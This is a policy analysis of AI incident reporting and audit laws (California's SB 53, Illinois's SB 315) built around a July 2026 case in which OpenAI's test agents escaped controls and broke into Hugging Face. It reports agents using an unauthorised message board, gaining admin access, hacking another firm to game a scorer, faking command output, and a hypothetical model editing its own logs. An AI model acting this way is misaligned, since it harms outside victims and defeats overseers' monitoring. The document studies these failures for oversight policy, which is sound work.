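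Secrecy can also weaken public demand because people may believe they already have access. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says that under SB 53 companies report severe incidents to the authorities, and that these are "then disclosed to the public". If researchers who follow American policy can get this wrong, someone like Gail, who hears that a state has passed a transparency law, can't be expected to ask who reads the reports. She may reasonably conclude that the problem has been dealt with and that she doesn't need to respond to the next letter asking for $25.

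California has been more open about other new technology. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has for years posted collision reports that name the companies testing self-driving cars. These collisions happen on public streets, so publishing a report reveals less than it would for a failure inside a laboratory. But the state could still publish the developer's name, the date and the category of each AI incident after a delay, and withhold the technical account. The expert group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53 recommended a reporting system like those in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The aviation system at least publishes accounts of what happened with the names removed, whereas SB 53 provides only for aggregate information.

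### Plans to send officials more

In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend SB 53 to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require developers to report more kinds of incidents to government agencies and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law.

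The Institute for Law & AI has proposed more detailed changes. Developers would have to report near misses and events that anyone can recognise, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a model bypassing its developer's controls, even if no harm followed. They would also have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. The state could compel records and testimony, examine the models involved, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. These rules would have settled the question Larkmoor's lawyers debated on 3 March.

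Both sets of proposals would make the office much better informed. The institute's would also let the office publish the findings of its investigations and issue anonymised warnings during the year, giving journalists more timely information than an annual total. The institute does not propose making individual reports public, and neither CalMatters nor Random Lengths News describes any such recommendation from the governor's experts. As Culpepper's theory would predict, the pressure for a stronger law has not extended to the more technical question of who may read the reports.

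## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything about the break-in, and state officials later said the company did not have to file a confidential report either. People still found out within days, so the case shows who acts when a serious failure at a frontier developer becomes public.

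### Who disclosed what, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first known attacks led by an AI agent. The next day, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

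Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It found the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own research systems.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier warnings. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, told its maker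 about the flaw the next day, and resumed hacking tests the day after that.

The public heard nothing about the May events until 5 August, when OpenAI staff described them at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI says the managers responsible for incident response had not understood in early July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. If so, poor internal reporting rather than concealment delayed the disclosure.

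OpenAI eventually disclosed a good deal. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how OpenAI had detected the break-in, whether similar events had come before it, and what instructions the agents had received. OpenAI's August report covered the first two but left out the instructions, as Forlini noticed. OpenAI and Hugging Face also revised their public accounts as they learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) argues that such corrections are a good sign as long as the companies date them and make them openly.

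### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprints. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it was scored so that their cheating would pass. Most news reports said the goal was to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

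The investigators could say much less about OpenAI than about its agents. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the damage, and whether its own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

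Readers discussed further limits of the investigation in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong. The investigators could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Because they were short of time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the break-in, to read the transcripts. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. OpenAI also covered computing that would have cost a customer about $400,000.

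One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access next time. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement gives some protection against misleading redactions, but it doesn't cover questions the investigators had agreed not to ask. A campaigner could learn from the report what the agents did each day, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had been negligent.

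### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, members of the California Assembly held a hearing on the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The break-in had hurt nobody, which ruled out three of the law's four kinds of incident.

That left the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July and thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although little evidence was public yet. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short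 of mass deaths.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the simpler explanation that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the statute's wording. On their reading, the gap is also harder to fix, because deleting the exclusion for tests would not have made the break-in reportable.

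The best evidence about deception came out 16 days after Snow spoke. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of their own commands. The faked output was mostly meant to fool an automated scorer, and only rarely seemed intended to deceive people. A lawyer could use those findings on either side. SB 53 gave the state no power to demand the transcripts and settle the matter itself.

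An earlier draft of the law had a lower threshold. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier wording might have covered the break-in. Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That reasoning makes sense for a stolen password, but it is much less convincing when agents escape their developer's control and attack another company, which is close to what the law's supporters had warned about. Currently, the state's first yearly total does not have to include the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI failure of 2026.

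### The response from July to November

| Date (2026) | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Public Citizen calls for hearings in Congress | Consumer group |
| 10 August | California Assembly members question officials | Legislators |
| August | Fifteen states demand information from OpenAI | Attorneys general |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Company |
| 3 or 4 September | Three state legislators ask developers for a safety pact | Legislators |
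| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Employee |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Attorney general |

Congress was slow to respond. In late July, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained that the break-in had not yet led to any significant congressional oversight. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called on members to obtain the incident reports and find out what happened between Hugging Face's discovery and OpenAI's. According to Mission Local, some members asked OpenAI for important records but got little. In November, Representative Ted Lieu was sponsoring an AI Kill Switch bill. The bill is weak evidence of public pressure, because a single member can introduce one.

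State attorneys general moved sooner. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand from 15 states. It also claims that OpenAI had "released" the model, but the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. As in the moratorium fight, attorneys general already had the staff and legal powers to act without waiting for a popular campaign.

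Eleven days after the California hearing, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger protection against models getting around a developer's internal controls. OpenAI's own monitoring had failed in this way, so the proposal was relevant. But the changes concerned what a company must watch for and prevent, and would not have let the public read an incident report.

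Accounts differ on how far the request reversed OpenAI's position. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the company among SB 53's opponents in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the shift a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom did not name SB 53 but asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones. Either way, OpenAI had gone from warning about the burden of separate state rules to asking for a stricter state rule.

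The three legislators who wrote the open letter were Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, each of whom had written his state's frontier AI law. They asked the leading developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development and let third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the agreement would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener was running for Congress and could hope to gain votes from the letter, but Bores had already lost his primary.

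Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. His criticism went well beyond the break-in. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development.

Company leaders made further concessions that week. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Newsom signed two of them the next day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of two developments that had convinced him the industry needed to slow down.

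The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also used the documents that SB 53 makes public. It said that OpenAI might have violated the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could make the accusation because outsiders could check both what OpenAI had promised and whether the assessments were missing.

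### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not under SB 53. He alleges the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The company replied that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI.

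Bonta had his own reasons to act. He was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A serious security failure a year later reflected badly on that agreement. The agreement also meant his office already had a relationship with the company to build on.

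The case has already revealed information that no voluntary report contained. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Many of these self-reported cases may have been minor. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which METR's investigators had no power to do.

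The civil penalty may do little to deter OpenAI. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, about two weeks of OpenAI's 2026 federal lobbying spending. A court could find many more violations, for example by counting misleading statements separately. But an order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

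### Did the public lead or follow?

One explanation for all this activity is that disclosure of the break-in alarmed voters who had not been paying attention, and officials and companies responded. The story was dramatic, and people could learn about it from the news without looking for it. Culpepper and colleagues' experiment with the Cambridge Analytica scandal also suggests that reading about the break-in would have increased support for regulation.

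The polls provide little evidence for this explanation. Annenberg's second survey found wide support for more regulation, but it ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, so the break-in could not have caused that support. The share of people who told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem rose afterwards, but only to 1%.

The timing fits better with the other explanation, that officials and companies led and the public followed. Legislators held a hearing, attorneys general demanded records and OpenAI asked for a stricter law before public attention rose sharply in September. The immediate cause of that rise was warnings from industry insiders, which covered much more than Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a public reckoning over those warnings.

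The break-in did not rouse more people by itself, perhaps because nobody was injured and the victim was a technology company that most people had never heard of. Gail might have heard the story on the radio in her dispatch office and found it alarming, but it gave her no bill to complain about and no local hearing to attend.

But the public may have influenced the response without taking any action. Politicians often respond to what they expect voters to care about later, and an election was less than four months away when OpenAI made its announcement. A company that expected a public backlash would also have reason to offer concessions early. We can't tell from the dates alone whether politicians and companies were anticipating public reaction or were sincerely concerned. Wiener and Bores had been writing AI laws before the break-in, so they needed little pressure from voters to act.

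The second explanation therefore works better, provided it includes employees. People inside the companies did more to get the public's attention than the incident reports did, though the break-in made their warnings easier to believe. The disclosure seems to have drawn attention mainly from people already paid to follow AI.

### Whether the remedies suit large developers

If companies helped lead the response, they may have steered it to their own advantage. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Fortune, said that OpenAI could absorb the cost of stricter rules more easily than its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports the argument that new requirements could protect OpenAI's lead. They could also make the company look responsible to investors and regulators just after its own failure.

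One reply is that SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds already spare small companies most of its duties, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The thresholds protect startups, but not every competitor. If the monitoring OpenAI wants cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while one with $600 million, just above the revenue threshold, would spend more than 8%.

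The other reply is that careful companies are at a disadvantage without a common rule. A California State Senate press release for SB 53 said the law would turn developers' voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". After the break-in, OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought large costs and delays to its research. A rival without them could catch up. OpenAI would gain from a rule that made every developer pay for monitoring, but the public would also gain if the monitoring worked.

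The criticism is a good reason to scale the duties to a company's size and to let someone other than OpenAI write the details, but not to leave developers unmonitored. OpenAI's August request did not ask for outsiders to see the results. That omission was the most convenient part of the request for the company, and the criticism does not address it.

### When no outsider is hurt

Hugging Face made it difficult and very risky for OpenAI to keep its role secret. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, had the skill to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, and published its account before it knew who was responsible. By the time OpenAI discovered its own role, the attack was in the news and law enforcement agencies had a report.

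The same agents' earlier misconduct inside OpenAI was handled differently. Staff noticed unauthorised internet access in May, but the public learned of it only about ten weeks later, when reporters and officials were already asking questions. OpenAI might never have mentioned it without the attack on Hugging Face.

Incidents with an outside victim can also go undisclosed. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. A small business or a school may not notice such an intrusion, or may mistake it for ordinary hacking. Even Hugging Face could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward.

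Companies that disclose incidents also draw more criticism than those that stay quiet. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times in a year. One developer's agents attack a company that goes public, and the developer faces investigations, a lawsuit and months of bad publicity. The other developer looks safe because its agents never leave its own network. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out therefore has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also reported agents getting into outside systems, and other developers may have had incidents they didn't report.

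METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event reveals something new about a model's dangers or a company's safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt. Either change would cover failures that no affected outside company, such as Hugging Face, makes public.

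## Published audits: Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor laws

An auditor working inside an AI company can find a failure before any outsider notices it or any victim complains. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an auditor every year and publish a version of the auditor's report.

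### What an audit report would show

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer whose internal model edited its own activity logs, has the same problem in 2028. If it files an incident report, the public will see at most an anonymised total of reported incidents, whereas an audit report would name the company.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, Larkmoor must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. The auditor checks whether Larkmoor followed the framework and met related duties, such as making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Larkmoor must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. But it can require the auditor to read them on Larkmoor's premises and forbid notes and copies.

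The auditor must report whether Larkmoor substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs. It must name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they had, and describe their method and the kind of information they saw.

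If Larkmoor had promised to check its logs for tampering every week and stopped in the spring, the auditor should report a material deviation. A campaigner would then learn which promise the company had broken, though perhaps not that a model had exploited the lapse. But if Larkmoor's framework had never mentioned tampering, the company could pass the audit. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much to promise on each. A company that promises little will therefore find the audit easier than a careful rival that promises a lot.

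The audit may also not cover whether Larkmoor filed its incident reports. The act limits the audit to one section, and the duty to report incidents is in another, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkmoor must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As in California, it must describe what it removed and why. Larkmoor must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted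 version. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### How the bill passed 52 to 5 and 110 to 0

Representative Daniel Didech had sought an audit law for more than a year. His February 2025 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required yearly audits and a published risk assessment every 90 days. He proposed audits again in a later bill that combined frontier safety with child protection.

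In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham, a fellow Democrat, proposed a bill much friendlier to developers. That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected them from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Cunningham later became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315, which contains no such protection and preserves people's existing legal remedies.

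Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the main sponsor of SB 315, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026, after the bill had been idle since April 2025. The Senate passed it by 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Democratic Speaker, Emanuel Welch, and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, became co-sponsors on the day of the House vote.

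LegiScan's record does not include the five senators' reasons for voting no, or the names of the companies and campaign groups that negotiated the wording or opposed it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later said that his company had played a key role in SB 53 "and other state laws", but did not mention Illinois. He was replying to criticism of, among other things, a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The blogger Zvi reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

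Little evidence suggests that public demand drove SB 315. The final version went from first amendment to House vote in 16 days, which left hardly any time for a popular campaign. The vote also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the insiders' warnings of September. Broad public approval probably helped by making a yes vote politically safe. Politicians of both parties were keen to be associated with the law. Pritzker called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), and Republican senators publicised the law on their website in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

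Developers also had less reason to oppose SB 315 than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have combined yearly audits with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 315 has no such ban, and most of its duties other than audits already applied to the same companies in California or were about to in New York. Latham & Watkins told clients that SB 315 would not require significant new spending for more than a year.

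SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask for the full audit report. It is unclear who wanted SB 315 to be weaker on this point, but few voters would have noticed the difference or the late changes to the audits in Adam's Law.

### California regulates the auditors

In California, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The laws set rules for people who audit AI systems but do not require any company to have an audit. The table compares them with SB 315, using Mondaq's description of the California laws.

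| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large developers must hire an auditor every year | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Auditors may apply for a state credential |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2029 | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer | No interest of any kind likely to impair objectivity | Yearly disclosure of relevant funding sources |
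| What it makes public | A summary and a redacted report | Information about registered auditors | No audit reports |

AB 1405 is much stricter than SB 315 about who can conduct an audit. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports for ten years. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

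SB 813 gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That might reduce the damages a careful company has to pay. But a bad audit could help the other side, which gives companies less reason to ask for one the more they have to hide.

The two states' rules would work well together, but California's registration rules currently seem to cover only audits needed for compliance with California law. An auditor could therefore spend months in San Francisco checking compliance with Illinois's SB 315 without having to register in California. The first large group of mandatory audits under California's rules will probably be the child-safety audits required by Adam's Law, which are due by January 2029.

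On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also asked experts whether state-credentialed auditors should work permanently inside frontier laboratories and check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The insiders' warnings were in the news by then, and public attention may have sped up California's plans, though it had little to do with the law in Illinois.

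### What METR saw and other readers did not

Nobody will publish an audit under SB 315 for at least another year, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how redaction can work. Anthropic removed some material from the internal version of its August 2026 report before publishing it. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version for METR's October review.

They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

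They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the company redacted from the public version. Anyone who read only that version would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have had a good reason to redact the examples, because an account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. SB 315 would allow the same redaction on grounds of cybersecurity.

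Publishing the review partly corrected the false impression. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers which conclusion they supported. This depended on Anthropic's goodwill, since the company could have vetoed the review.

In November METR published the results of a longer investigation with much more access. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

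In a review it published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An auditor under SB 315 could report a similar finding by comparing a company's published rule with internal evidence. Outsiders could then ask why the company had not acted, even if they could not check the evidence themselves.

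METR's terms let it tell readers whether important conclusions rested on redacted evidence. SB 315 has no such rule. Larkmoor would have to describe its own redactions, but the auditor would not have to say whether they changed what a reader would conclude. Requiring this would make the public version much more useful without revealing trade secrets.

### An auditor the company chooses and pays

SB 315 lets the developer choose its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the findings, but the auditor will still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

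Suppose an auditor has five clients and expects to make $1 million a year from each for another four years. If a critical report makes one client leave, the auditor loses $4 million. If it writes a lenient report and someone exposes it, all five leave and the auditor loses $20 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. An auditor with only one client loses $4 million in either case, so leniency is more profitable unless exposure is certain.

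Publishing an audit makes its errors more likely to be exposed, because the company's own employees can read the report and will notice if it is wrong. Publication works less well if the company redacts the passages they would object to. Large companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still find those audits useful. But after Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of listed companies, and Illinois has nothing similar for AI.

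An auditor's independence can also depend on non-financial ties. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and close ties to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. SB 315 bars only financial interests, so it would not exclude an auditor for such ties, though the auditor might have to list them as conflicts. California's broader wording could exclude some people whom Illinois would allow.

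Amodei had announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Six METR researchers got that access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the news the best he had seen all week. Six people with daily access will probably learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, but Anthropic can end this arrangement, which it could not do if a state law required it.

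A stricter independence rule would also make auditors harder to find. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants often lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Public assessors would not need to please a client, but they would depend on legislators for staff and money. The institute warns that a proposed federal testing rule would let developers release a model if the government missed its deadline.

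### Enforcement by the attorney general

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer for skipping an audit or breaking SB 315's other main rules. The emergency management agency can impose penalties only over registration and fees, such as $1,000 a day for failing to file the yearly statement identifying a company and its owners. The maximum penalty in a case brought by the attorney general is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine, though it would then have to explain this to its customers.

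The attorney general also has to judge the redactions without an automatic right to see the redacted text. The law allows only necessary redactions, so an excessive one is a violation, but officials may not be able to spot it in the copy they receive. They might get the full text through an investigation, as California's attorney general did with some of OpenAI's records, but they would first need a reason for suspicion.

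A person harmed by a model cannot sue for a violation of the act. Legislators often leave out such a right because private lawsuits can turn small paperwork errors into expensive settlements, which is a fair concern when a law depends on new and untested auditing methods. The victim can still sue under ordinary negligence law and use a published audit as evidence. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to audits. A company that takes this advice too far might limit its most damaging discussions to its lawyers so that the auditor doesn't see them.

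Illinois at least requires large developers to cover the emergency agency's costs of running the law, so the state's own part of oversight does not depend on the legislature funding it each year.

### Who would use the reports

Few people will read an audit in full. The misalignment section alone takes up more than 60 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Most people will rely on the few who have the time and knowledge to read one, as Downs expected. Zvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, discusses agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions and with access to sensitive resources.

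An auditor's finding that a company had not substantially complied would be easy for journalists to report, because it fits in a headline, names the company and is signed by the auditor. The public might hear about it on the radio. A clean report is barely news, and reporters are unlikely to examine its redactions, so a lenient auditor may get little press attention.

Investors have money at stake and can pay experts to read the reports. Mondaq advises them to check whether a company has been audited and how it dealt with any deficiencies. But investors won't always want what the public wants. METR's November findings came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and an investor could easily read a doubling in the speed of development as good news.

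Insurers and large business customers can ask for more than the public gets. SB 315 does not stop a developer from showing them the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and an insurer can refuse to write a policy without seeing the report. They would use what they learned to set premiums or choose products and have little reason to tell anyone else.

Rival developers would read the reports closely. They might copy a better safeguard or fix a weakness they share, which would benefit everyone. They would also look for clues to how a competitor trains its models, which gives companies a legitimate reason to redact some details. A company with a poor audit might lose customers to a rival that advertised a good one, even if the attorney general never acted.

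Campaigners would gain the most from the public version because they have no other access to the audit. The watchdog group that could not afford to investigate an anonymised total would start with a company's name, a promise it broke and the auditor's explanation. The group could ask legislators to obtain the redacted part, or compare this year's recommendations with next year's to see whether the company had followed them.

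Congress could override state audit laws before the first Illinois report is due, as the FRONTIER Act would have done. SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires substantially equivalent audits.
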